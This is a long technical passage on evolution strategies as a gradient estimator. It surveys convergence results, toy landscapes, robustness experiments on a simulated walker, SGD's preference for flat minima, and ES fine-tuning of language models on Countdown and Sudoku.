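They can also cancel. If the ridge narrowed in half of its side directions and widened equally in the other half, its slope would not change. If the reward curves downwards equally in every direction, copies at the same distance all lose the same amount, so their order stays the same. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, use this fact to explain how a language model can improve while all of its copies score worse than it does.

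### What the convergence proof establishes

Raisbeck and colleagues' proof that ES converges to finite differences relies on this shell. Because every copy is at nearly the same distance from θ, adjusting the learning rate removes every difference between the two methods except that ES does not subtract F(θ). This adds a term to the ES update, F(θ)/σ times the average of the noise vectors, which goes to zero as the population grows.

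The two steps of this argument rely on different limits. The shell becomes thin as d grows, while the extra term vanishes as N grows with d held fixed. The average of N noise vectors has a length of about √(d/N), so if d grows and N does not, the extra term gets longer. It vanishes only if the population grows faster than the number of parameters, which is impractical for a large network.

When there are fewer copies than parameters, the extra term can be much larger than the rest of the update. If the reward is locally linear, the ratio of their lengths is roughly F(θ) divided by the standard deviation of the copies' rewards. For example, if a walking network's reward is 6,000 and its copies' rewards have a standard deviation of about 300, the extra term is about 20 times as long as the rest.

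Mirrored sampling repairs the argument because it makes the noise vectors average exactly zero for any population size. The argument then requires only that the noise vectors lie in a thin shell, meaning that their lengths are nearly equal, and this holds for large networks. So the ES that Salimans and colleagues ran, without the conversion of rewards to ranks, is a finite-difference method along random directions, with steps of length σ√d.

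Lehman and colleagues could accept all of this. They use "finite differences" to mean a method that makes tiny changes to find the slope at one point, and they say explicitly that they don't want to debate what else might qualify. Raisbeck and colleagues draw the test points for their finite differences from the same normal distribution as ES, which means steps of 8.2 for the walking network. A good part of the dispute is therefore over the definition of finite differences. Specialists in optimisation without derivatives have not settled it either. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) lists finite differences and Gaussian smoothing as separate methods and derives separate conditions for each on the sampling radius and number of samples.

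Raisbeck and colleagues also claim that the distinctions drawn by Lehman and colleagues fade in high dimensions, but their proof doesn't support this. The effect of dividing by the distance fades with dimension, but if σ stays fixed, the gap between J and F can grow with dimension, as it does on the ridge. They grant that the two gradients agree only if the sphere of copies is small. They then argue that ES is unlikely to work with a larger sphere, since finite differences would have to work equally well at that size. That wouldn't be surprising, because finite differences with such large steps would also be climbing J. They may still be right about practice if the reward is nearly linear or quadratic across the shells that people use.

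An experiment could check this by training the same networks with tiny steps and with large ones, but the follow-up by Allen and colleagues used σ = 0.02 for every method. They trained simulated robots on four tasks with ten random seeds. The table gives the mean reward near the end of training, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Task | ES | Finite differences | Finite differences with older results |
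|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,657 (837) | 1,717 (154) | 2,345 (552) |
| HalfCheetah | 4,822 (697) | 5,266 (759) | 5,110 (811) |
| Hopper | 1,813 (672) | 3,314 (137) | 3,393 (201) |
| Walker2d | 1,720 (731) | 2,108 (603) | 2,496 (757) |

Finite differences came out ahead of ES on all four tasks, though clearly so only on Hopper. The two methods differed mainly in how they spent their trials. ES tested mirrored pairs, while the finite-difference version tested the same number of independent copies, and so twice as many directions. It estimated the current network's score from the average score of the copies, which makes it very close to an ES without mirroring. The comparison therefore says little about the size of the steps. (Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard policy gradient method, beat every entry in the table except the two finite-difference scores on Hopper.)

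The last column is better evidence for the finite-difference view. Allen and colleagues wanted to use late results from copies of an earlier version of the network. Such a copy does not belong to the current cloud under the smoothed-objective reading, but it can still contribute a slope under the finite-difference reading, because its distance and direction from the current parameters are known. Old copies lie at varying distances, so dividing by the distance matters here. Reusing them allowed about a third more updates in the same amount of simulated experience, although batches made entirely of old results did worst.

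### How small σ has to be

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* supplies the condition on σ that the convergence proof lacks. It considers ever larger networks and lets σ depend on d. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, so that the radius of the shell goes to zero, then ∇J converges to ∇F. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Within some fixed distance of the current parameters, the reward has a continuous gradient, and a limit that does not grow with d governs how abruptly that gradient changes.
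- Further away, the reward may have jumps, but neither it nor its gradient grows faster than some power of the distance.
- The length of the parameter vector and the length of the gradient do not grow with d.

As σ decreases, the shell eventually shrinks into the region where the reward is smooth, and jumps in the reward outside that region stop mattering. If the gradient changes at most in proportion to distance, the error is at most on the order of σ√d.

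When σ shrinks exactly as 1/√d, the radius of the shell stays constant. The effect of constant curvature still cancels by symmetry, but the effect of changing curvature remains, so the update converges to something other than the ordinary gradient. When σ shrinks more slowly, the radius grows, and for some smooth rewards the gap between the update and the ordinary gradient grows without limit. The paper demonstrates this with cubic polynomials, which include the ridge with k side directions. The ridge's slope, 1 − 100kσ², can follow any of the three regimes, depending on how fast σ shrinks as k grows.

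The theorem describes a sequence of networks and cannot tell us whether 8.2 is a small radius for one particular walker. That depends on how much the gradient of its reward changes over such a distance. There is some reason for optimism about very wide networks, which, with suitably scaled parameters, behave almost linearly as their parameters change. For right-or-wrong rewards the theorem can hold in an unhelpful way. If F is flat around the current parameters, an ES with a small enough σ converges to a gradient of zero and learns nothing. An ES that does learn from such a reward must be using a σ large enough for its copies to cross the jumps. (An average over many questions has many small jumps, and may look smooth from a distance.)

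EGGROLL, the algorithm the paper introduces, uses noise that is not normally distributed. To save computation, it builds the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two thin random matrices. At rank one, the lowest possible rank, these are a single column and a single row, so a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. But EGGROLL still weights each noise matrix by its reward, as if the noise were normal, so the log-likelihood derivation no longer applies exactly. The paper proves that the update still converges to the ordinary gradient, even at rank one, under a stricter condition on σ. Unless the reward's curvature becomes steadier as the network grows, σ has to shrink faster than 1/d.

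Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, analysed the update with σ and the rank r fixed. For small σ, the average update is ∇F + (σ²/2)∇(ΔF), as before, plus a term proportional to σ²/r. That term also depends on how curvature changes, so on a quadratic reward EGGROLL recovers the ordinary gradient exactly at any rank. On other rewards, the average update need not be the gradient of any function. Kaya and Hashemi prove that an update of this form is guaranteed to be a gradient only if the noise has the same distribution in every direction, which EGGROLL's noise does not at any fixed rank. They also constructed a reward for which, at σ = 1, F and the smoothed objective share a peak, but rank-one EGGROLL moves away from it. Rank-two EGGROLL moves towards it.

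They found nothing so strange in a real network. They perturbed blocks of 256 weights in a small language model and averaged the update over 8,192 mirrored pairs. The update's cosine with the gradient from backpropagation was between 0.980 and 0.984, depending on the rank. Their formula for sampling error, with no bias from σ, predicts 0.981 at rank one and 0.984 at rank eight, so smoothing explains hardly any of the shortfall from 1. However, changing only 256 weights puts the copies 16σ from the original. Changing all 600 million or so would put them about 1,500 times further away.

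## Controlled comparisons on digits, toy problems and a simulated walker

In 2017 Uber AI Labs released five papers on training neural networks with evolutionary methods. Two of them are about how ES relates to ordinary gradient training, and their conclusions seem opposed. Zhang and colleagues compared ES with exact gradients on handwritten digits and found it nearly identical to SGD with added noise. Lehman and colleagues found that ES took different paths from gradient descent on toy problems and produced sturdier networks on a walking task.

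Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley co-wrote both papers and saw no conflict between them, because the noise scale σ was 0.002 for the digits and 0.02 for the walker. The lab likewise wrote in its summary that ES acts differently from SGD "with a large enough perturbation size parameter".

### Checking the estimate against the exact gradient

On MNIST, a standard collection of labelled images of handwritten digits, backpropagation gives the exact gradient, so the researchers could compare it with the ES estimate at every update, which games do not allow. The network had 3,274,634 parameters in two layers of image filters and two ordinary layers. The reward of a perturbed copy was the negative of its error on a batch of 50 images. The researchers used ES for all the updates and the exact gradient for the same batch only for comparison.

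With 10,000 copies, the correlation between the two averaged 3.9% and hardly changed over 2,000 updates. The network trained with ES reached 96.99% accuracy on the test images, against 98.69% for SGD after the same number of updates. Comparing the methods by number of updates favours ES, since each ES update took 10,000 runs through the batch, while SGD needed one run forwards and one back. But the aim was to find out how much a poor estimate reduces the learning from each update, and a correlation of 3.9% was enough to learn most of the task.

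SGD does not have a perfect compass either. When Zhang and colleagues drew two batches at random and calculated the exact gradient for each, the two gradients correlated at only 39%. Suppose each is the gradient for the whole training set plus independent noise. Then one batch gradient correlates with the whole-set gradient at about √0.39, or 62%, and the ES estimate correlates with it at about 0.039 × 0.62, or 2.4%. (This is arithmetic, and the study did not measure either figure.)

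The accuracy formula matches the reported 3.9% only if the copies came in mirrored pairs, although the update printed in the paper uses N independent noise vectors. A rough calculation suggests that the copies were paired. The researchers used raw rewards, so with independent noise the reward shared by all the copies would not have cancelled out. An untrained network guessing among ten digits has an error of about 2.3 on the measure they used. With σ = 0.002, this shared term would have added a random vector about 21,000 long to the estimate. Even if the true gradient had a length of 10, the correlation would have started near 0.05%. Subtracting the average reward would have removed the shared term, but the correlation should then have been higher than 3.9%. The study also took its population size from Salimans and colleagues, who used mirrored pairs.

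### A noisy SGD that learns like ES

A low correlation could mean that ES follows the gradient badly, or that it follows something else. To distinguish these, Zhang and colleagues modified SGD to imitate ES. At each update they took the exact gradient and added an independent random vector, scaled so that the sum had the same correlation with the gradient as the ES estimate had. For a correlation of 3.9%, the added vector has to be about 26 times as long as the gradient. This modified SGD tests no perturbed copies, so if the copies in ES contributed anything to learning beyond a noisy gradient, the two methods' performance should have diverged.

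Given the same sequence of batches, the two methods had almost identical learning curves, down to the small dips and rises. Each method drew its own random noise, so the shared dips must have come from the shared batches.

Because the stand-in takes little compute, the researchers could also use it to predict how ES would do with populations too large to test. They trained each version 20 times, for 40,000 updates each time.

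| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 99.11% | 0.10 |
| Stand-in with 20% correlation | 98.99% | 0.11 |
| Stand-in with 4% correlation | 98.39% | 0.13 |

They concluded that ES would match SGD at a correlation of about 20%. The remaining gap of 0.12 percentage points is tiny, but it is about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. They then held the parameters fixed and added copies a thousand at a time until the estimate reached a 20% correlation, which took about 274,000 copies. Raising the correlation fivefold had taken 27 times as many copies, which roughly fits the accuracy formula, where correlation grows with the square root of the number of copies.

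They also tried two variants of ES. In one, each copy changed a single block of at most 5,000 parameters, which is closer to the textbook method of changing one parameter at a time. With 50,000 such copies, the network learned as well as it had with 10,000 copies that had every parameter changed. Combining the noise vectors into an update took 1.4 seconds instead of 90.

In the other variant, each copy got its own random sample of training images instead of sharing one batch. Accuracy after 2,000 updates rose from 96.99% to 97.44%, and the learning curve became smoother than SGD's. An estimator that averages over all the copies should benefit from this change, because the average covers many more images. A rule that kept only the best copy might well have done worse, since a copy could score best by drawing easy digits.

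Population size also limited the accuracy ES reached. On a smaller network with 28,938 parameters, ES with 10,000 copies levelled off at about 98.7%. Doubling the training time did not get it to 99%, but raising the population to 50,000 did. As far as the researchers knew, no evolutionary method had reached 99% on this task before.

All this is strong evidence for the gradient reading at σ = 0.002. It also extends slightly beyond "small" noise, because with so many parameters, a noise scale of 0.002 puts the copies about 3.6 from the current network. That is not so far short of the 8.2 for the walker, although the two distances are only loosely comparable because the networks and tasks differ. The reward on digits must have been close to linear or quadratic over that distance, or the changes in its slope must have largely cancelled.

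The learning curves don't show where in parameter space the networks ended up. Two equally accurate networks can differ greatly in how well they withstand random changes to their parameters, and Zhang et al. did not measure this robustness. They expected ES to diverge from finite differences as σ grew, but left that question to their colleagues.

### Five landscapes with two parameters

Lehman and colleagues began with rewards that depend on only two parameters, so that each search can be plotted as a path in two dimensions. On each reward function, they compared ES with a fixed σ to gradient ascent with a fixed learning rate. For gradient ascent, they estimated the gradient using tiny central differences, one parameter at a time.

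The Donut is a round hill with a pit of zero reward at its summit. The finite-difference method and ES with σ = 0.002 both climbed to the rim of the pit and stayed there. With σ = 0.04, ES stayed slightly farther out, so few of its copies fell in. With σ = 0.16, it moved the current parameters into the middle of the pit, where the reward is lowest.

This is the correct solution to the problem ES is given, which is to maximize the average reward of the perturbed copies. Copies scattered widely around the middle of the pit mostly land on the surrounding high ground. If the pit had a radius of 0.1, for instance, 82% of them would land outside it at σ = 0.16, but only 4% at σ = 0.04. The average reward of the copies is therefore high, even though the current parameters earn nothing. That would be a poor result for anyone who trains with ES in order to use the single network with those parameters.

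The Narrowing Path is a ridge that rises and narrows to the right, much like the ridge in the earlier example. The finite-difference method followed it to the end. With σ = 0.12, ES stalled early because too many of its copies fell off the sides. It got further as σ shrank.

On Fleeting Peaks, large noise helped ES. The ground rises to the right, but a row of small peaks interrupts the climb. With σ = 0.16, the peaks were too small to affect the average much, and ES went past them to the highest ground. With σ = 0.048, it moved from one peak to the next and got stuck on the last. With σ = 0.002, it never left the first, and neither did the finite-difference method.

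In the Gradient Gap landscape, a strip of zero reward cuts across a smooth slope, and the ground on the far side is higher. A method that takes tiny steps finds no slope inside the strip. ES with σ = 0.18 crossed it because some copies landed on the far side and their rewards moved the average across.

But a method could also cross a gap by moving forward blindly. To test for this, the Gradient Cliff has the same slope and drop, but nothing worth reaching beyond the drop. Here ES with σ = 0.18 stayed on the high ground before the drop.

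Momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent, carries part of each step over into the next, as a heavy ball keeps rolling when the ground levels out. With enough momentum (a setting of 0.8 or more), the finite-difference method also crossed the gap, but on the cliff the same momentum carried it into the zero-reward area. Momentum depends only on the slope already travelled, whereas ES had rewards from copies on the other side, so it crossed only when there was more reward to be gained there.

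I don't think this should much trouble someone who sees ES as gradient estimation, since all of these paths climb the smoothed objective.

The landscapes refute the narrower claim that ES always approximates the slope of the reward at the current parameters. A finite-difference method with steps of about 0.16 would also have measured rewards across the gap, but the comparison did not include one.

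Two-dimensional toy problems can also mislead us about large networks. In the walker, even the furthest of 10,000 copies moves only about 0.08 along any direction chosen in advance, so ES can find a better region across a gap only if the gap is very narrow in the direction that matters. The penalty for being on a narrow ridge, however, adds up over thousands of directions. ES's tendency to avoid narrow regions therefore seems more likely to carry over to real networks than its ability to cross gaps.

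Another of the lab's experiments fits this. In a game where the player has to come up for oxygen, ES settled into never surfacing, because surfacing means giving up reward for a while. It didn't learn to surface until the researchers added a reward for exploring new behaviour. Uber AI Labs noted that OpenAI, which used its own settings, had not reported this problem.

### How well the walkers withstand noise

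If ES favors parameters whose perturbed copies also do well, a network trained with it should keep more of its reward under random parameter changes than one trained by another method. Lehman and colleagues tested this on the simulated humanoid. They trained the same network architecture, with two hidden layers of 256 units and about 167,000 parameters, by ES, by a genetic algorithm (GA), and by the policy gradient method TRPO. They took ten independently trained networks from each method, all with a reward of about 6,000, roughly the level at which the humanoid walks competently.

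| | ES | GA | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to parameters in training (σ) | 0.02 | 0.00224 | none |
| Updates or generations | 100 | 1,000 | 350 |
| Practice | 1,000,000 episodes | 62,505,000 episodes | 21,504,000 time steps |

For each network, they measured the average reward over 1,000 trials. They also made 1,000 perturbed copies with σ = 0.02 and ran each copy for 100 trials. The robustness score is the median copy's reward divided by the original's.

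The ES networks scored higher than both the TRPO and the GA networks (p < 0.01). The TRPO networks also scored higher than the GA networks (p < 0.01), even when the GA networks were tested only with the noise level from their own training, which was about a ninth as large.

The GA's last place matters for the larger dispute because it resembles natural selection more than the other methods tested. In each generation, it kept the best 5% of its 12,501 networks and discarded the rest. GAs can be competitive with ES. A GA from the same lab trained networks with over four million parameters to play Atari games, and scored 10,500 on Frostbite, where ES scored less than 1,000.

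The GA's walkers were probably fragile because a GA selects each network on that network's own score. A network on a narrow fitness peak can be selected even if most of its offspring will score badly. Selection does disfavour fragile lineages in later generations, but Lehman and colleagues describe such pressure towards robustness as often only a "second-order effect". They could not give the GA the same noise as ES, because mutations that large too rarely preserved what the parent could do. Robustness in this experiment came from averaging over perturbed copies, so it is a poor reason to think of ES as closer to selection.

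The comparison was uneven, however, because the main test used σ = 0.02, the noise ES had trained with for 100 updates, while TRPO had never trained with parameter noise. This is a fair test of whether ES does what the smoothed objective implies, but it does not establish that ES networks are more robust in general. A cleaner control would have been ES with a much smaller σ on the same task, so that only the noise scale differed. That might have been impractical, because the researchers expected the walking task's own randomness to mask the effect of small changes.

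The robustness score also does not account for the size of the weights. Noise of 0.02 does more damage to a network whose weights are around 0.05 than to one whose weights are around 0.5, so a training method could score well just by making the weights larger. Salimans and colleagues shrank the parameters at each update partly to stop them outgrowing the noise, and the walker experiment used their settings, so this explanation is less likely for ES but still possible.

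It is also unclear which part of ES produced the robustness. The smoothed objective is the obvious candidate, but noise in the updates could also explain it. With 5,000 mirrored pairs and 167,000 parameters, the accuracy formula gives a correlation of only about 17% between the update and the gradient. Random sideways steps make it hard to stay on a narrow peak, whatever the objective. Noisy SGD of the kind used on the digits might have reached a robust solution for that reason alone.

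All of this evidence comes from one task. Lehman and colleagues speculated that networks robust to changes in their parameters might also cope better with random events in their environment or with new opponents, or be easier to compress, but they tested none of these ideas.

A network that ES has made more robust can still be harmed by noise, even noise of the size used in training. Dailey and colleagues used ES to train a digit network with 60,000 parameters, with 16 noisy copies and a σ of 0.04, twenty times the value in the earlier digit study. The current network kept improving, but the noisy copies did worse than it did for nearly all of the training.

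### Whether SGD also prefers flat regions

The walker experiment did not compare ES with SGD on a fixed dataset. In that setting, SGD is also noisy because each batch is a random sample, and researchers have long debated whether this noise leads SGD to flat regions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly. If it does, robustness to perturbation would be a weak way to distinguish the two methods.

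The best-known evidence that it does comes from Keskar and colleagues in 2017. They found that SGD settled in flatter places with small batches, which are noisier, than with large ones, according to *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026).

*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a more direct test, again on MNIST with batches of 50. The researchers saved a network at various points during SGD training. From each one, they continued training without noise, using the gradient for the whole training set, so that the network moved to the bottom of its current valley. The results indicated that, after the opening phase of training, SGD had been moving between valleys and tended to move to flatter ones.

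SGD's noise may even be better than the noise in an ES update at selecting flat solutions. According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), SGD fluctuates most in the directions where the landscape curves most sharply. This helps it escape sharp regions and makes its noise more effective at selecting flat solutions than noise that is equally strong in every direction. On a locally linear slope, the sampling error of ES is equally strong in every direction, as the earlier calculation of its accuracy showed. So if ES favors flat regions more than SGD does, the probable reason is its smoothed objective rather than its noisy steps.

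Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, dispute that SGD prefers flatness. They studied a network simple enough to solve exactly, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. As with the two numbers that had to multiply to 1, infinitely many settings of this network compute the same function. Some are far sharper than others, so one can ask which of these equally good settings SGD picks.

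Their analysis starts from an earlier result, that SGD with a small learning rate η behaves as if it were minimising the loss L plus a penalty. The smoothed objective adds a penalty too, and it helps to set the two side by side:

SGD: L + (η/4) × (average squared length of the batch gradients)

ES: L + (σ²/2) × (total curvature of L) + smaller terms

The penalty for SGD depends on how much the gradient varies from batch to batch. Near a good solution, most of that variation comes from label noise, the part of the labels that the network cannot predict. The penalty therefore pushes SGD strongly to make the network less sensitive at outputs with noisy labels, and only weakly at outputs with clean ones. When all the outputs are equally noisy, the flattest solution has the lowest penalty, but otherwise SGD moves to a sharper one. In a deep network with two outputs, where one has labels ten times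 as noisy as the other's, SGD picks a solution about ten times as sharp as the flattest one.

Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in more realistic networks, including transformers, the kind used in language models. In the simple network, switching from SGD to the gradient for the whole training set stopped the sharpening, so batch noise was responsible. They suggest that text has very uneven label noise, because a word like "the" is often easier to predict than a noun or verb. Their theory covers only small learning rates, and they acknowledge that very large ones might suppress the effect.

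The ES penalty does not depend on the labels. It is proportional to total curvature, which Xu and colleagues also use to measure sharpness, and *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* reports that close relatives of ES also favour low total curvature. In this theory, SGD is drawn to flat regions only when the data favour them, while ES is always drawn to them to some degree, and the pull grows with the square of σ. At σ = 0.002, the multiplier on total curvature is two millionths. A total curvature of 1,000 would add only 0.002 to the loss, so it is unsurprising that the digit study found no sign of this effect.

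Gradient methods can also favour robust regions. Sharpness-Aware Minimization, a family of methods that the statistical physics review also covers, uses ordinary gradients to minimise the loss of a perturbed network. It is deliberately designed to produce roughly the effect that ES gets as a by-product of testing copies of the network at a distance from the current parameters.

Dinh and colleagues raised another objection to comparisons of flatness in 2017. In some networks, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged but can change the usual measures of sharpness by any amount. The walker's units do not allow this exact rescaling, but differences in the size of the weights would still distort a comparison of its robustness scores with those of other networks.

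An experiment on digits could settle part of this. It would train one network with ES at a large σ and another with SGD plus matched noise, then compare how much accuracy each keeps when its weights are randomly changed by the same amount relative to their size. The noisy SGD would share the sideways steps of ES but not its smoothed objective, so any difference in robustness would suggest that the smoothing caused it.

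## How thirty perturbed copies can improve a large language model

The digit study tested 10,000 copies per update on a network of 3.3 million parameters, or one copy for every 330 parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 copies per update on language models with billions of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is one copy for every 230 million parameters. The accuracy formula gives such an update a cosine of about 0.000065 with the gradient, which puts the two within 0.004 degrees of perpendicular. To match the digit study's correlation of 3.9%, the algorithm would have to test about 11 million copies per update.

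In their slides for a 2026 conference, Qiu and colleagues listed the small population as part of the "main surprise". Malladi and colleagues had already tuned larger models with a single mirrored pair per update, but Qiu and colleagues also claimed that ES could beat the reinforcement learning methods that now dominate the tuning of language models. Such a result is hard to explain if ES takes steps almost perpendicular to the gradient.

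### The Countdown test

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The models had already learned language from large amounts of text (pretraining), and the experiment trained them further on this one task (fine-tuning).

Qiu and colleagues used a simple form of ES, without mirrored pairs, ranks or parameter shrinking. They converted the rewards to z-scores and used the same settings, including σ = 0.001, for every model. Each copy always chose its most probable next word, so differences in score came only from the changed parameters. They trained each model for 500 updates on 200 puzzles and tested it on 2,000 others. If every copy attempted all 200 puzzles, training each model took 3 million attempts. The reinforcement learning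 runs were given the same number.

The main competitors were PPO, which Allen and colleagues had also used for comparison, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same question and makes the choices behind the above-average answers more likely. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved by three models of the Qwen2.5 family. GRPO appears twice because the researchers ran two software implementations of it. They also ran a variant, Dr. GRPO, with the second implementation.

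| Parameters | Untuned | PPO | GRPO, first version | GRPO, second version | Dr. GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |

ES scored highest on these three models and on the other four in the study. Its lead on the smallest model was 0.9 points, which could be chance with 2,000 test puzzles. Its lead of nearly 17 points on the 3-billion-parameter model is too large to be chance.

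The size of the lead depends heavily on which reinforcement learning implementation is used for comparison. On the smallest model, one GRPO implementation solved 0.5% of the puzzles and the other solved 13.0%. Someone who ran only the weaker one would have concluded that reinforcement learning fails on this model. Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of settings per model for PPO and the weaker GRPO, but the paper's appendix lists only one standard configuration for each of the stronger versions. More tuning might have narrowed the gap further.

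Qiu and colleagues claim only that ES is competitive on mathematics benchmarks, for which other groups had already refined reinforcement learning. Even that claim may be slightly too strong, because they had no separate validation set and chose which ES models to present partly by their scores on the same benchmarks, which they describe as standard practice. They also used ES to raise a 3-billion-parameter model's score on small Sudoku puzzles from 2.5% to 69.5% (66.5% according to the appendix), and a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI from 0.2% to 29.5%. These are large improvements from populations that never exceeded 50, whether or not ES beats a well-tuned GRPO.

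### Few directions that matter, or many good solutions nearby

Qiu and colleagues suggested that an older result might explain this. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) asked why a few hundred or a few thousand examples are enough to tune a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. They found that tuning works about as well when the changes are restricted to a space with far fewer dimensions. According to *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), even a small subspace chosen at random often works, and Morris and colleagues recently taught a model mathematical reasoning tasks by changing just 13 parameters.

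Because a random subspace works, the set of good solutions must be very large. A random line through a room always hits a wall, the floor or the ceiling, but it almost certainly misses any particular speck of dust. In the same way, a random subspace would almost certainly miss a small set of solutions. It must therefore be possible to change the model's parameters in most directions without much harm.

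This would help ES, because noise in directions that don't affect the reward does no harm. Suppose, as an illustration, that the reward depended on only 1,000 independent directions. ES would still perturb all 7 billion parameters, but only the part of the update within those 1,000 directions would matter. The cosine between that part and the gradient would be √(30/1,030), or 0.17, which is as high as for the walker's updates with 5,000 mirrored pairs.

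A related proposal is that a long random step rarely does much damage if the landscape curves sharply in only a few directions. According to *Neural Thickets*, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a small number of directions account for most of the improvement in reward from tuning a language model.

Gan and Isola themselves claim that versions of a pretrained model that do better at particular tasks are densely packed around its weights, and their paper takes its title from this claim. They suggest this could combine with Liang and colleagues' finding: pretraining leaves the model in a broad basin, within which only a few directions matter for a given task.

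Dailey and colleagues' own training runs contradict the idea that ES doesn't need a gradient, although they considered it plausible given the earlier results. In that account, if better versions are so common, a few of 30 random copies would be better than the current model, and ES would move towards them, as older evolutionary methods do.

### Every copy worse, and the model still improves

They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 500 updates on Countdown and, in a separate run, on four-by-four Sudoku. They kept the settings of the earlier Countdown work, with 30 copies and σ = 0.001, but every copy attempted the same 800 problems at every update. They also scored the current model on those problems, which the algorithm never does, and recorded the fraction of copies that scored higher.

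At first, a good share of them did. Partway through training the fraction fell to about zero, but the current model kept improving. The researchers saw the same thing in OLMo 2, a language model from a different family, and in the 60,000-parameter digit network. They trained the digit network from random weights, so the effect does not depend on a dense set of good solutions left by pretraining.

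The effect is strongest when every copy attempts the same large set of problems. With a small set, rewards are noisier and a few copies score higher than the current model by luck.

To see why the copies did worse, Dailey and colleagues saved the model every 100 updates and perturbed each saved version in 300 random directions, at nine distances. Around the original model, the copies' average score stayed about the same at every distance, while the spread of their scores grew in proportion to the distance. An even slope would produce this pattern, with as many copies uphill as downhill. By update 100, the average clearly fell with distance. By update 500, on Sudoku, copies at the distance used in training scored several standard deviations below the current model. Training had apparently moved the model onto a ridge, where almost every long random step leads down.

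Many selection rules would have failed in this case. The Berlin students' rule of 1964, which kept a new setting only if it was no worse than the old one, would have rejected all 30 copies and left the model unchanged. Replacing the current model with the best copy would have made it worse.

ES can still improve the model because its update does not use the current model's score. The z-scores compare each copy's score with the copies' average, so the update would be the same if all 30 scores fell by 10 points. A copy that lies slightly uphill tends to score above average, so the update moves towards it. The update also moves uphill when it moves away from a copy that scores below average, because such a copy tends to lie slightly downhill.

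This works only if the ranking of bad copies still contains information about the slope. The reward counts right answers and has no gradient to check against, so Dailey and colleagues tested this indirectly. They used the same 300 directions at different distances to see whether those that did relatively well at a large distance also did so at a small one. In most cases they did, though the correlation weakened as the gap between the distances grew.

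The test is weaker than it looks, because curvature alone can produce a positive correlation. Suppose performance falls steeply on both sides of the model in one direction and gently on both sides in another. Copies in the gentle direction will do better at every distance, but moving the model that way gains nothing. Mirrored pairs could distinguish slope from curvature, because they cancel the effect of curvature. Training itself provides more direct evidence, since a model could hardly keep improving if its updates contained no information about the slope.

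### Following only the best copy

Dailey and colleagues also tried a version that used only the best of the 30 copies at each update. It scaled that copy's noise down to the length of a normal ES update and added it to the model. Over 500 updates on Sudoku, the model improved even while the copies were worse than it was, but it improved clearly less than with ordinary ES.

If ES is a gradient estimator, we can work out roughly how much slower this rule should be. On an even slope, how far a copy lies uphill varies like a normal random number, and the largest of 30 such numbers averages about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. When the best copy's perturbation is shrunk to the length of an ES update, it moves the model about 0.37 times as far uphill as ES does by averaging. Noise in the scores weakens both methods by the same factor, so the ratio changes little.

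Picking the best copy also estimates the gradient, but more crudely. Both rules follow the slope on average, and ES gets more from the same 30 tests because it uses the results from the other copies too. The experiment therefore cannot show that ES is a different kind of process from selection, but it shows that most of ES's advantage at this scale comes from averaging rather than from finding a good copy.

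### Why a step that is nearly all noise can help

Dailey and colleagues divide each update into a signal, the part along the gradient, and noise, the part perpendicular to it. With d parameters and N copies on an even slope, the noise is about √(d/N) times as long as the signal. For 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, it is about 15,000 times as long.

The number of parameters affects only the noise, and 30 copies are enough to make the signal reliable. If the correlation between a copy's score and how far it lies along the gradient is 0.5, Dailey and colleagues' formula for a linear reward gives a 99% chance that the update's component along the gradient points uphill. At a correlation of 0.1, the chance is 71%.

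On an even slope, the sideways movement would cost nothing. On a ridge it costs something, and the model assumes a landscape that curves downwards by a constant amount in each direction. Write C for the total of these curvatures, |g| for the steepness of the slope and ρ for the correlation just described. Leaving out smaller terms, the average copy differs from the current model by

−σ²C/2

and one update changes the current model's reward by

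αρ|g| − α²C/(2N)

where α is the learning rate, which in this version also absorbs the division by σ.

Curvature lowers the performance of the updated model far less than that of a copy, because the update is a shorter step. With σ = 0.001, a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model lies about 84 from the original. The update uses α = 0.0005 and averages 30 directions that mostly cancel, so it moves the model only about 7.6. The loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so a step 11 times shorter makes the loss 120 times smaller.

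An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose the average copy scores 6 percentage points below the current model, the copies' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the slope alone would give them a standard deviation of 0.5, so ρ is 0.5. The best of 30 copies typically scores about 4 points below the current model. The update gains 0.125 points from its signal and loses 6/120, or 0.05, to curvature, so the model improves by 0.075 points. That is less than one extra problem in 800, but 500 such steps would add more than 37 points if conditions stayed the same.

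Without the averaging, the sideways part would subtract 30 times as much, or 1.5 points, and the model would get worse. Averaging 300 copies instead of 30 would add at most another 0.045 points per update. In practice, Dailey and colleagues drew 30 separate updates at each of several population sizes and found that the average improvement rose with the population up to around 30 copies, then levelled off.

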